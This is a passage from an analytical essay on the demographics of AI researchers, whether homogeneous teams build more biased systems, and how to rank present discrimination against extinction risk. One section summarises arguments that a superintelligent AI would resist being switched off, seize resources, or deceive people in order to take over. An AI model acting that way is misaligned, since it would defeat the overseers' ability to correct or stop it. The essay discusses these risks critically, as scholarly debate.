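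Neither definition fits AI researchers well. The software list covers about 6,000 new doctorates a year, but a narrower count in the same chapter includes only about 440 new AI PhDs taking jobs in universities, government and industry across the United States and Canada, so most of the 6,000 are unlikely to be AI specialists. Counting only degrees with "artificial intelligence" in the title is too narrow, because very few universities use the official code for that subject and most register their AI students under general computer science.

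The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* is more useful for tracking change. Every year the association asks computing departments in the United States and Canada about their students and staff, and 141 of the 226 it invited replied in the latest round. The departments that reply vary from year to year, and the larger, more research-intensive ones may reply more consistently, so a change in the respondents could look like a change in the field. To avoid this, the association calculates trends only from departments that replied every year.

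The Computing Research Association reports that women earned 23.6% of computer science doctorates in 2024–25, or 414 of the 1,757 for which departments knew the graduate's gender. Departments didn't know the gender of another 152 graduates, so women's share of all the doctorates could be from about 22% to about 30%, depending on how many of them were women. These figures cover all of computer science, though AI and machine learning now account for more new doctorates than any other specialty.

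That share has barely changed in five years. It is higher than in the decade before, when women earned an average of under 19% of doctorates in AI and computer science in North America, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Diversity Report*. The two figures don't cover exactly the same degrees, but together they suggest a modest rise that has since stalled.

Women's share of professorships has changed more. In departments that answered every year, women went from 16.1% of full professors in 2020 to 20.1% in 2025, and from 24.8% of assistant professors to 28.4%. Women make up 26.4% of all computing faculty, but that figure slightly overstates their share of those who do research, because it includes teaching professors, 34% of whom are women. Women hold 22.5% of the non-teaching posts that the Computing Research Association classes as "researcher".

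### Race and residency in the United States

The percentages below come from the survey's 2025 tables, which cover all of computing, not just AI, and include a few Canadian departments. The survey records race only for residents and groups everyone else as "nonresident". Women's share is a percentage of people whose gender the departments knew, and the other columns are percentages of people whose residency and race they knew.

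| | Women | Nonresidents | Asian residents | White male residents | Black residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New computer science doctorates | 23.6% | 64.2% | 11.1% | 15.5% | 0.9% |
| Assistant professors | 28.3% | 21.4% | 39.8% | 20.0% | 2.0% |
| Associate professors | 23.2% | 4.0% | 38.5% | 38.2% | 2.5% |
| Full professors | 20.3% | 2.5% | 33.4% | 47.8% | 1.4% |

Crawford's phrase "white guy problem" fits the full professors fairly well, since nearly half of them are white men, but it fits the new doctorates much less well. Fewer than one in six of those are resident white men, though some of the nonresidents are white men from Europe and elsewhere. The rows differ partly because people's residency status changes. A student from Beijing counts as a nonresident when she graduates and as an Asian resident once she has settled permanently, which helps explain why Asian residents are 11%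 of new doctorates but 40% of assistant professors.

Black researchers are scarce in every row of the table. In 2025 the responding departments awarded computer science doctorates to 14 Black residents, three of them women. They received 0.7% of all the doctorates, 0.9% of those in the table and 2.6% of those that went to residents of known race. All three percentages are correct, so a writer can accurately put the Black share at under 1% or nearly 3%, depending on which doctorates are counted in the total. The count of 14 excludes Black students on visas, such as those from Nigeria. Hispanic residents received 26 doctorates, only two of which went to women.

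Across all ranks, 2.2% of faculty are Black residents and 2.8% are Hispanic residents. The association's summary gives 1.1% for each group, which matches its table for full professors rather than all faculty, so other articles may well cite the lower figure.

Older figures aren't a reliable baseline for measuring a trend. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* cites an estimate that Black people might be under 1% of AI researchers, and calls the figures on race less reliable than those on gender. Gebru's figure of one in a thousand at the 2016 conference came from counting the people she could see in an international crowd. The 0.9% figure is for American doctorates, a different population, so the difference between the two isn't evidence of a ninefold increase.

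The tables have no column for class or family income. Rumman Chowdhury's remark about the income of "Doomers" therefore needs evidence of another kind.

### Countries

No country produces a majority of AI publications. Authors at Chinese institutions contributed to 17.8% of them in 2024, compared with 11.1% for Europe, 7.6% for India and about 7.3% for the United States. Authors in Sub-Saharan Africa contributed to 0.8%, and those in Latin America and the Caribbean to 1.2%. These figures come from Stanford HAI, which counts a paper once for every country involved and includes only publications in English.

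The database has no country for 39.3% of the papers. If those papers were distributed like the rest, China's share would be about 29% and sub-Saharan Africa's about 1.3%. The share of papers with no country jumped in 2024, when the American share fell by three percentage points, so incomplete records may explain part of that fall.

The most influential AI papers come from fewer places than AI papers overall. American institutions contributed to 46 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2024, down from 64 in 2021, and Chinese institutions contributed to 41. Someone worried about a narrow field could reasonably care more about these papers than about all of the roughly 258,000 published, because other researchers build on the most-cited work.

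Location is also a poor guide to where people come from. The database uses the address of an author's employer, so a Kenyan at Stanford counts as American. Nonresidents earned 55% of the American doctorates in "AI software" subjects in 2024, so research from American universities involves a more international group than the country totals suggest. Those people may not think differently, however, since they have attended the same American graduate schools.

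### People who study catastrophic risk

Bristow and colleagues give no numbers for the charge that alignment researchers are mostly highly educated white men. Testing it requires deciding who belongs to the group, which could include people who publish on AI safety, people employed to reduce catastrophic risk, or anyone who fears a catastrophe, whatever their job.

*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed 93 researchers, mainly people who had attended the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The survey's organisers invited attendees who had published at least one paper or held a senior post, and found others through social media and by searching for people who had written influential papers. Of the 93, 32 did technical research, 26 studied AI together with its social setting, 25 worked on governance and 10 worked on ethical or other normative questions.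 The sample mixes the safety and ethics communities, so it can't be used to describe the people who study extinction risk from AI.

Of those surveyed, 47.3% were in North America and 44.1% in Europe, which leaves about eight people for the rest of the world. AI research as a whole is much more spread out, with North America, Europe and Central Asia together accounting for about 35% of AI publications whose region is known. The gap is so large that the safety and ethics community is probably more concentrated in rich Western countries than AI research is, but some of the gap must come from recruiting at one conference and through the organisers' own contacts. Volunteers for the 2022 survey of language-processing researchers were also unevenly spread, with 58% in the United States.

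The data also lend some support to "highly educated". In the survey sample, 67.8% held a doctorate or were working towards one, while 42% of Zeki's American authors and inventors held one. The figures aren't quite comparable, because the survey counts people who haven't finished their doctorates and its organisers looked for established researchers.

The gender balance of AI safety research is harder to estimate. *Whose Safety?* (2026) identified 2,182 papers on AI safety from 2020 to 2025 and found 97.1% of them at conferences and other venues for machine learning and language processing. If the people who write these papers resemble everyone else who publishes there, women's share of first authors should be between the 10.6% at ICLR in 2020 and the 23.2% at the language-processing conferences. That would make safety research about as male as the technical fields around it, and more male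 than the AI ethics community if ethics attracts more women. But this estimate is a guess, since people who write safety papers could differ from others at the same conferences.

Many of those papers also have little to do with extinction. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, accounts for 34.9% of all the papers. Another 19.3% are about red-teaming, in which researchers try to make a system misbehave, and 18.2% are about training models to behave as intended. Researchers can do any of this work because customers want reliable software. Counting every author as someone who fears a catastrophe would probably make the people who do fear one look more like the rest of AI research than they are.

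*Whose Safety?* gives firmer evidence of uniformity in methods. Automated measurements appear in 93.8% of the safety papers and 68.5% of the ethics papers. Only about 1% of the safety papers study people, and 0.8% use evidence from deployed systems. This is a lack of viewpoint diversity, or at least of variety in what researchers accept as evidence. Hiring more women with the same technical training might not change it. Roytburg and Miller also found that safety and ethics researchers are unusually far apart in the wider co-authorship network, so neither group is well placed to learn the other's methods through collaboration.

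Participant lists from fellowship programmes and surveys of effective altruists, who look for the most effective ways to do good, would partly show who studies catastrophic risks from AI, but both sources are biased. Fellowship programmes mostly take people at the start of their careers, so their participants could be quite different from the people who direct research. Many effective altruists work on global poverty or animal welfare and have no professional connection with AI.

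A convincing comparison would also need more people than the conference survey had. In a random sample of 93 people, 25% of them women, the margin of error is about plus or minus nine percentage points. A sample that size couldn't distinguish a group that was 20% women from one that was 30%, and most of the recent estimates for AI research fall within that range.

### Company staff

These counts describe universities and published authors much better than they describe companies. Among 2025 computing PhD graduates of American universities whose departments knew where they went to work, about 62% entered industry, after which the Taulbee Survey no longer follows them. Authorship data don't fill this gap. Industry accounted for 11.5% of AI publications with known affiliations in 2024. Its contribution to the 100 most-cited papers fell from 17 in 2021 to six in 2024, even as its share of notable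 new models grew. Counts of papers therefore miss a growing part of the work that people worry about, whether they fear biased products or extinction.

The older estimates for companies are rough. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* cites figures of about 25% for women in computing generally and up to roughly 5% for Black workers at technology companies. Neither figure is specific to AI research, and a company-wide average can overstate or understate diversity among researchers. For example, a firm could employ equal numbers of men and women, but have many of the women in marketing and recruitment and almost none in research.

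An outsider can't correct for this without help from the company. If a firm publishes nothing, or stops publishing, outsiders have only the names on papers and staff pages, which omit people who work on secret projects or don't sign their work. A company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, which employs both safety researchers and other researchers, could fairly easily check whether the safety researchers are more homogeneous. It would need the gender, race and nationality of both groups, broken down by seniority to show who makes the decisions.

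## Whether a homogeneous field builds more harmful systems

Even a complete count of who works in AI wouldn't show that a different workforce would build better systems. The argument that it would has four premises:

- The people who build AI come from a few groups.
- Teams drawn from a few groups overlook or discount harm to everybody else.
- That harm is serious.
- A more diverse field would do less of it.

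The figures on authors, doctorates and professors leave little doubt that the field is homogeneous, and few people would call Porcha Woodruff's arrest a trivial harm. The dispute is about whether homogeneity causes such harm and whether diversity would reduce it. Even if homogeneity does cause harm, adding diversity might not prevent it. A team of young men may miss a fault that affects old women, but an old woman who joins the team may miss it too, or point it out and be ignored.

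There is fairly good evidence from medicine that a group's make-up affects what it works on. The evidence that women or minorities write less biased software is poor, and a field experiment with about 400 programmers found no sign that they do. The same experiment did find that men tended to make the same mistakes as one another, which is a reason to expect mixed groups to predict better, even if no member is fairer than any other.

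### Choosing problems

Gebru makes the causal argument in *Race and Gender*: "Who creates the technology determines whose values are embedded in it." One of her main examples is machine translation. She argues that Google's and Facebook's tools worked best between English and other Western languages because researchers and their funders care most about their own languages. In 2017 Israeli authorities arrested a Palestinian because Facebook had translated his "good morning" from Arabic into Hebrew as "attack them".

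Gebru finds it hard to imagine that mistake in a field dominated by Arabic speakers. This is plausible for the translation, but her account of the arrest includes other causes that Arabic-speaking engineers would not have removed. Nobody read the original post before the arrest, and Palestinians were more likely than others to be under surveillance. She also asks whether researchers would be working on drones that identify people if health agencies, not the American military, paid for most AI research. If not, a change of funder could redirect the field without replacing any researchers.

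Medical patents provide better evidence because researchers can count them. Rembrand Koning, of Harvard Business School, and two colleagues analysed 441,504 American biomedical patents from 1976 to 2010. They classified each invention as focused on women, men or neither, using software that indexes medical texts. In The Conversation's *Too few women get to invent*, Koning reports that inventions by women were 35% more likely to benefit women's health than inventions by men. Men's patents more often contained words such as "prostate" than "menopause".

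Koning found the difference even within narrow areas such as atrial flutter, a heart rhythm disorder, so women working in different branches of medicine can't fully explain it. Women were also more likely to test whether a treatment affects the sexes differently, for example through side effects. *While women inventors focus more on women's health*, a press release from the American scientific society AAAS, describes a comparison between all-female and all-male teams. That comparison can't show how much difference one woman makes on a team of five men.

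Koning and his colleagues calculated that equal numbers of male and female inventors would have produced about 6,500 more inventions focused on women, an increase of 12%. The increase is worth having but modest for such a large change in the workforce.

Other causes must also have contributed to the rise in patents focused on women. In three of the five years from 2006 to 2010, the United States granted more patents focused on women than on men. Yet teams with at least as many women as men accounted for only 16.2% of patents in 2010, up from 6.3% in 1976. If those teams were 35% more likely than others to focus on women, their growth would have raised the share of patents focused on women by only about 3%. Funding, demand or a change in what men chose to study probably caused much of the remaining increase.

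The results may not carry over well to AI. Sex affects what people need from medicine more than what they need from a spreadsheet or a route planner. The Conversation reports a difference of only 12% for published research, which is closer to what many AI researchers produce. The study also concerns inventions that nobody made. Its results suggest that a more diverse AI field would build some different things, but not that its products would be less dangerous.

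Koning's figures concern gender, but he gives one example involving race. Patricia Bath, the first Black woman to receive an American medical patent, invented a laser treatment for cataracts after observing that Black Americans were twice as likely as white Americans to suffer from blindness. Her case shows how background can direct a researcher's attention, but it does not show that only a Black doctor could have done the work, since anyone could have read that statistic.

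### Noticing failures

The best-known evidence of biased AI products is now mostly of historical interest. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. They used official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament, from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist settled each person's skin type. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, reported these error rates:

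| Company | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

People usually summarise the study with two error rates from different companies, 34.7% for the worst-served group and 0.8% for the best-served. The 34.7% is IBM's rate for darker-skinned women, and the 0.8% is the highest rate that any of the three companies had for lighter-skinned men. IBM's own gap was slightly wider, from 34.7% to 0.3%.

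Poor photographs don't explain the pattern. The South African pictures had consistent poses and lighting and included people with a wide range of skin types, yet every mistake Microsoft's program made on them involved a darker-skinned woman. A buyer who looked only at overall accuracy, which ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%, would not have seen this.

Buolamwini and Gebru found that the products failed some people far more often than others. Their study doesn't show why, because they collected no information about the teams that built the products, and the companies did not disclose their training data. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one collection of faces that researchers commonly used at the time, and 86.2% of another. Similar training data could have produced the errors regardless of who wrote the code.

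Buolamwini and Gebru included Face++, a Chinese company, to see whether the country of origin mattered. It did almost exactly as badly as IBM on darker-skinned women. The reason may be that neither company employed many such women, or that neither had enough photographs of them. Separating these explanations would require evidence from companies where only one applies, such as a company with a diverse staff but skewed data.

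Research on face recognition, where software decides whether two pictures show the same person, has the same limitation. *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, O'Toole and colleagues, 2009) compared software from Western countries with software from East Asia. In one test, each did better on faces from its own region. In a more general test, both did better on white faces, which were the majority in the database, but the gap was much larger for the Western software.

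Alice O'Toole, one of the researchers, blames the training data. Identity Week's *Fears over racial bias in face recognition systems* quotes her as saying that if a training set is strongly biased towards one race, "your algorithm will do better recognizing that race". In the second test, software built by East Asian developers still did better on white faces, which supports her explanation.

In 2019, NIST, the American government's standards institute, ran a much larger audit, testing face-recognition software on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. According to CPO Magazine's *NIST face recognition study finds that algorithms vary greatly*, accuracy varied widely between companies, and many Chinese programs were better at matching East Asian faces. A company's location affects both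 whom it hires and which photographs it can easily collect, so we can't tell from this pattern either whether the staff or the data made the difference.

*Gender Shades* is better evidence of how testers' backgrounds affect what they test for. Earlier researchers had used country of origin as a stand-in for race, and one government test of gender classification covered ten places, none of them in Africa or the Caribbean. Gebru writes that she and Buolamwini, two Black women with different skin tones, drew on their own experience when they decided to sort the results by skin type and gender together. Averages for women and for darker-skinned people would each have shown a problem, but neither would have shown how badly the software did on darker-skinned women.

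Buolamwini and Gebru themselves report that earlier research had already shown that face-recognition systems used by American police were less accurate on women, Black people and people aged 18 to 30. Their story makes it plausible that researchers' backgrounds affect what they look for, but it can't show how often a more typical team would have missed the problem.

An engineer's background may matter most when a standard test would find nothing wrong. Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas and white people as whales, and Gebru writes that it made both mistakes equally often. An engineer who compared the error rates for Black and white users would have found no bias. The gorilla label was far worse because racists have long compared Black people to apes. A Black engineer is probably more likely to think of checking for it, though a white engineer who knew the history could check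 too.

Microsoft and IBM released new versions of their software within six months of the study's publication. Neither company is likely to have changed its workforce much in that time, so outside pressure can probably get a company to respond without new staff. But the pressure came from two Black women, so diversity among a company's critics may matter even where diversity among its programmers doesn't.

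### Combining errors

A mixed group can also do better because its members make different mistakes. Suppose several people forecast a number and the group adopts their average. The group's squared error then equals the average of the individual squared errors minus the variance of the forecasts:

(group forecast − truth)² = average of (forecast − truth)² − average of (forecast − group forecast)²

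This is an identity, so it holds for any set of numbers. If the true value is 10 and three people all forecast 14, each is off by 4, which gives a squared error of 16. The variance is zero because they agree, so the group's squared error is also 16. If they forecast 14, 14 and 6, everyone is still off by 4 and the average individual squared error is 16. But the group's forecast is now about 11.3 and the variance is about 14.2, so the group's squared error falls to about 1.8.

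Disagreement doesn't always make a group more accurate. If the true value is 10, forecasts of 14, 14 and 20 vary more than three forecasts of 14, but their average of 16 has a squared error of 36 rather than 16, because the third person is much further off. Variety also doesn't help if everyone has made the same mistake. Forecasts of 12, 14 and 16 average 14, so the group is exactly as wrong as if all three had said 14. Biased data can cause this by pushing every forecast in the same direction, however different the people using the data are.

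The variance in the formula measures how much the forecasts differ, not how much the forecasters differ in gender or nationality. The effect of demographic diversity on errors therefore depends on whether people from different groups make different mistakes.

### An experiment with 400 programmers

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, tested this and compared the two usual explanations for biased software, biased data and biased programmers. They asked about 400 machine-learning programmers to write programs that predicted people's performance on a maths test from the kind of biographical details found in a job application. Each programmer ran their program on 20,000 new people. The researchers could check all 8.2 million predictions against those people's real scores from an international survey of adult skills.

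Most of the programmers were taking a university boot camp, where the task was a graded assignment, and 60 were freelancers. Women made up 29% of the programmers. About 5% were Black or Latino, while 52% were East Asian, 28% white and 15% Indian.

The researchers divided the programmers at random into four main groups:

- One group received biased training data. A shorter account, *Biased Programmers?* (2020), calls this a "dataset of convenience", made up of people who fit common expectations about who is good at maths.
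- Another received representative data.
- A third received the biased data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The last received the biased data, the reminder and a jargon-free paper on how to correct for unrepresentative samples.

The researchers also varied the rewards for good predictions. They tested for discrimination by having the programs assess pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender.

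Most of the bias came from the data. Better data reduced it, and about a third of the benefit came from programmers with better data working longer and responding more to rewards. The reminder improved accuracy, but mainly by making predictions less erratic rather than less biased. The technical paper helped programmers who understood it, but most who received it did not follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of programmers who received only the reminder.

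Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or minority programmers wrote less biased code, or that programmers who scored low on a test of unconscious bias about gender and careers did. This counts against the idea that a company can make its products fairer just by hiring different programmers.

The researchers could randomly assign data but not gender or ethnicity, so the men and women may have differed in other ways that affected their code. The sample included well over 100 women but only about 20 Black or Latino programmers, too few to rule out a sizable difference for those programmers. The participants were also mostly early in their careers and worked individually on a short assignment, whereas large teams build most commercial systems.

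A more basic limitation is that Cowgill and colleagues chose the problem and supplied the data. In a company, employees decide what to build, which data to collect and whether the result is good enough to sell. If diversity matters mainly at those stages, an experiment on writing code would not detect its effect.

Even when a system's bias comes from its data, the workforce may be partly responsible, because years of unequal hiring can help to produce that data. Gebru discusses a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned after finding that it marked down applications containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". She argues that such tools learn from past decisions in a hostile industry and then select more of the people who were already advantaged, whose success becomes training data for the next round. Putting a team of women in charge of the tool would not change the old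 hiring records, though the team might refuse to use them.

The finding that favours diversity is that two men's prediction errors were more likely to be correlated, so averaging their predictions tended to preserve the errors. Averaging a man's predictions with a woman's combined information that was equally useful but uncorrelated. Suppose each programmer's expected squared error is 16, with errors equally likely to be too high or too low. Averaging the predictions of two programmers whose errors are uncorrelated reduces the expected squared error to 8, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 12.

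Fewer errors don't necessarily mean less discrimination. If every program underestimates women by five points, their average does too. VentureBeat corrected its report on the experiment after misinterpreting the findings, but the corrected version still concludes that diverse teams reduce the chance of "compounding biases". The evidence shows only that mixed groups predict more accurately. The researchers also averaged the predictions of programs that people had written separately, whereas members of a real team talk to one another. If a confident colleague persuades everyone to make the same forecast, the benefit of averaging disappears.

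### Presence without authority

The arithmetic above weights everyone's forecast equally, which few employers do. If a manager gives the two forecasts of 14 a combined weight of 90% and the forecast of 6 a weight of 10%, the weighted average is 13.2 and the squared error is about 10. If the manager ignores the third person, the squared error goes back to 16, the same as if the company hadn't hired her.

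Gebru's account of her time at Google illustrates how this can happen. In an interview with MIT Technology Review two weeks after Google ended her employment, she said that managers had already been diluting her team's findings before the dispute over "Stochastic Parrots". That paper cited 128 sources, and the team had sought comments from people who build language models and from people likely to disagree with it. When managers objected, she wrote a six-page response and asked for a discussion. By her account, a vice-president replied asking her to confirm that she had complied.

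She told the magazine that researchers like her cannot help if the people with power have no incentive to change anything. Their work then becomes what Mitchell called a "fig leaf". Google declined to comment on the interview, so this is one side of a disputed case. Even by her account, the team had some influence. Other teams flooded it with requests, and some senior managers in Google's cloud business were very supportive. One case can't show how often companies overrule the people who notice problems.

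Patents provide some broader evidence that people change what a team does when they have the authority to choose its direction. *Female Inventors and Inventions* (Koning, Samila and Ferguson, 2019), an earlier version of the patent study, found a stronger focus on women's health when the lead inventor was a woman. Women who lead projects may differ from other women in seniority or specialty, so leadership may not explain the whole difference.

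Gebru's proposed remedies include protection for whistleblowers, outside oversight of technology companies and more independent research. These would help people of any race or gender who discovered a dangerous fault, and a company could adopt them without hiring anyone new. She also wants the people most affected by a technology to have a large say in it from the start, much as Crawford and Calo did.

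### Fair access to the profession

Excluding people from AI for reasons unrelated to their ability wrongs them, regardless of how it affects products. The experiment by Cowgill and colleagues is therefore not an objection to the case for fair access. Women have as much right as men to be paid for writing code, even if their code is just as biased.

The relevant evidence is about barriers, some of them at national borders. In *Role Models in AI*, an interview for AI4ALL, Halmi quotes Gebru as saying that half of the Ethiopians who apply for American or British visas are refused, so some people win university places they can't take up. Nigerians might have to apply six months ahead to attend a conference in Canada, and then pay for flights and an expensive registration. The organisers may not want to exclude anyone, but Gebru argues that they won't know about these obstacles unless somebody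 in the field tells them.

Employers have also used poor tests of ability. Gebru describes an aptitude test IBM created to select programmers, which relied on mathematical trivia, logic puzzles and word games. Google later dropped brain-teasers from its interviews after internal studies found they were unrelated to job performance. A useless test is unfair to everyone who fails it, but it shuts out one group more than another only if that group fails it more often or is discouraged from applying.

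Unequal numbers alone do not prove unfair treatment, since people may differ in what they want to study or in what their schools offered them. Comparing employers who recruit from the same pool is more informative. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that people complained about women making up only 14% of Google Research's hires, while 39% of the people her manager, Samy Bengio, hired were women. If those figures are right, a shortage of qualified women can't fully explain the 14%, although Bengio's part of the organisation may have been hiring for different kinds of work.

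The case for fair access and the case for better products can lead to different policies. A company that wants women or Black researchers only because they may notice more faults has a reason to stop recruiting them if they don't. It may also expect them to spend their time on other people's mistakes, an extra burden that Gebru calls a "minority tax". Someone who cares about fair access would object to both. But if a company removed every unfair barrier and still hired fewer women than men, the fair-access argument would give no reason to complain. Someone who wanted mixed teams for better products might still want the company to hire more women.

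## Ranking present discrimination against possible extinction

Someone may object to the make-up of the AI field because it is unfair or because it leads to biased products, but ranking either complaint above extinction takes further argument. People who rank present harms first usually give four reasons:

- The harm is certain, while extinction is speculative.
- It falls on people who are already disadvantaged.
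- We know how to reduce it.
- Whoever builds AI now will shape every later decision about it.

Those who put extinction first appeal to its scale and permanence, to how little effort goes into preventing it, and to the interests of future people. Most of them are defending claim B, so their reasons need some adapting to support claim A.

A simple calculation of expected harm ranks extinction far above present discrimination, unless the probability of extinction is minute. But the calculation also requires an estimate of how much a given programme would lower that probability, and nobody has a reliable one.

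### Documented harm and speculative harm

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, argues for starting with the suffering that existing technology can already cause. Biased decisions, surveillance and manipulation are documented, whereas the four researchers think the case for extinction by a rogue superintelligence rests on dubious assumptions. One species usually wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and they think AI is in no position to do any of these to humans. People supply AI's electricity, chips and cables, so a superintelligence would presumably want to keep them alive. A fully automated economy would end that dependence, but each step towards one would be a "checkpoint" where people could see the danger and intervene.

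Richards and colleagues weaken this argument with one of their own examples. In the Late Devonian period, spreading plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to kill three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. They mention this to show that intelligence doesn't decide which species survives, but it also fits Critch and Krueger's account, in which people die as a side effect of changes to the Earth. The argument also depends on people stopping at the checkpoints.

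The mathematician Olle Häggström adds that a machine without robots could still act through people, by persuading or deceiving them. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, rests the case for existential risk on three claims: it is possible to build a machine far better than people at whatever taking over the world requires, developers could build one fairly soon, and its goals may conflict with human welfare unless they take great care. Almost any goal would give such a machine a reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources. Häggström admits that nobody has proved the claim about goals. He also accepts that if Meredith Whittaker is right that the whole danger is "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", there is a strong case for spending the resources elsewhere.

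Extinction may not require a rogue machine. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen argues that the main danger is the power superintelligence would give people, along with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end* describes a RAND report with a similar scenario, in which people use AI to design a new pathogen and release it in several places. But RAND concluded that current safeguards prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons. Richards and colleagues also accept that misuse or malfunction of ordinary AI could kill millions, so they disagree with Nielsen mainly about whether everyone could die.

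A danger can be both speculative and probable. AI Impacts, a research organisation, asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Half of those who answered said 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that 2,778 of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited took part. Margaret Mitchell, who ignored her invitation, suspected that junior researchers and people eager to be heard were more likely to reply. She also complained that AI Impacts had left out the leading conferences on AI ethics.

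Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey. Respondents had to assume in some questions that machines would one day outperform people at every task, and he doubted that most of them were analysing the risk carefully. Katja Grace, who helped lead the survey, answered that it was important to know whether researchers were concerned. That defence is reasonable, but it means the 5% is a measure of opinion. It shows that many informed people take extinction seriously, but is much weaker evidence of whether the true figure is 5%, 0.5% or 50%.

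People also don't need a high probability before they act. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle that the bigger the potential damage, the lower the bar for taking a risk seriously. The computer scientist Stuart Russell applies a similar principle to AI. According to Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Russell suggests that we might accept a one-in-100-million risk of extinction, while some chief executives of AI companies acknowledge a risk of about one in ten. Their figure is a guess too, but it would have to be ten million times too high for the real risk to be at the level Russell suggests.

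Software certainly does harm now, but how much depends on what would happen without it. A review of Russell's book *Human Compatible* on the weblog Slate Star Codex, *Book Review* (2020), complains that the most popular examples of algorithmic bias involve conflicting definitions of fairness, which human judges can't satisfy all at once either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a court's software assesses 200 defendants from the city and 200 from the countryside. In both groups, 75% of those it labels high-risk reoffend, as do 25% of those it labels low-risk, so the labels are equally reliable for each group.

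Now suppose that 100 of the city defendants reoffend but only 60 of the country defendants do. For the labels to be equally reliable, the software must have called 100 city defendants high-risk and only 20 country defendants. It wrongly called 25 of the 100 city defendants who did not reoffend high-risk (25%), but only 5 of the 140 country defendants who did not (under 4%). A human judge with equally reliable labels would produce the same gap.

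The reviewer had never seen proof that algorithms are generally more biased than people. If they aren't, replacing human decisions with automated ones may add little discrimination overall. But Buolamwini and Gebru found that the software worked badly on darker-skinned women, which is a fault whichever definition of fairness is used. A faulty program can also repeat the same mistake in every court that buys it, while a prejudiced judge affects only one courtroom.

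### Who bears the harm

Moral views can settle the ranking for some people regardless of the odds. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, break the disagreement over AI research into four choices: how advanced the systems under study should be, how far ahead to look, how much uncertainty to accept, and whether to focus on extreme effects. They observe that someone who believes in helping the worst-off first will probably work on fairness, regardless of how they weigh the certainty of effects against their extremity.

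But extinction would kill the worst-off as well. A woman whom the police have wrongly arrested has an interest in both better face recognition and staying alive. If a benefit to her should count for more than the same benefit to a rich man, then the loss of her life should also count for more than the loss of his. Someone who valued only equality might reach a different conclusion, because extinction would leave no one worse off than anyone else. Häggström cites a report by Andrew Critch that a small percentage of AI professionals think universal death would at least be fairer. But most people who want to help the poor want to improve their lives, which extinction would not do.

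Concern for disadvantaged people makes more sense as an objection to who bears the burden of preventing extinction. The bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, warn that longtermism can give people licence to sacrifice the rights and interests of those alive now. They note that the philosopher William MacAskill, a prominent longtermist, concedes that it favours moving resources away from the global poor. They contrast longtermism with African ethical traditions of solidarity and ubuntu, which allow some partiality towards people alive now and may condemn imposing a sacrifice on one person to help many.

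This is a good reason not to strip poor people of their rights in the name of survival. It is less clear that the same reason forbids a government from funding safety research with money that could have gone to a fairness programme. The government would be failing to provide a benefit rather than taking away a right, and everyone alive has a stake in the research. Jecker and colleagues want people to take existential risk seriously alongside other urgent concerns, and to give special attention to disadvantaged groups in the transition to a society with more AI. They don't conclude that diversity or fairness should come before preventing extinction.

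### Knowing what to do

Engineers can test a product for bias today and see whether a fix worked, but nobody can run that kind of test on a superintelligence that doesn't exist. Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote him asking how we can "productively worry" about a planet nobody has set foot on.

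Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, answers that when to start work depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the danger will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. He also thinks Ng's comparison leaves out the large sums companies are already spending to build more capable AI. He suggests that a closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

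Russell answers the objection that the risk is too far off well, but he doesn't show that the distant problem should come first. A government could fund asteroid defence and still spend much more on hospitals. An asteroid is also an easier problem than AI, because astronomers could calculate its path and engineers would know roughly what to do. Häggström acknowledges that nobody has presented a convincing plan for giving a superintelligence safe goals, so work on present harms is more tractable.

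A programme to diversify the workforce has only part of that advantage. Microsoft and IBM improved their facial analysis software within six months of a critical audit, but there is only weak evidence that women or minority programmers write less biased code. The case is stronger if the aim is fair access. An employer can drop a useless aptitude test and see whether more women pass its selection process, without having to prove anything about its products.

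### Influence over later decisions

Hiring a more diverse group of developers now could have effects that outlast their first product. Jecker and colleagues suggest that when developers are mostly white, male and Western, they may miss what a more diverse group would notice, and their views can come to seem natural because nobody around them disagrees. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustice from today's algorithms could have long-lasting and irreversible effects on inequality. If so, a scholarship might do more good than any single fix to an algorithm, since its holder could influence hundreds of later decisions.

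Gebru's experience at Google is a reason for caution, because people can join a company without gaining any say over what it does. A more basic problem is that extinction would prevent all later decisions, so the more someone cares about who makes them, the more they have to lose from it. If the decisions include whether to release a dangerous system, the argument becomes a version of D, and the diversity programme is valuable partly as a way of preventing extinction.

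### The reasons for putting extinction first

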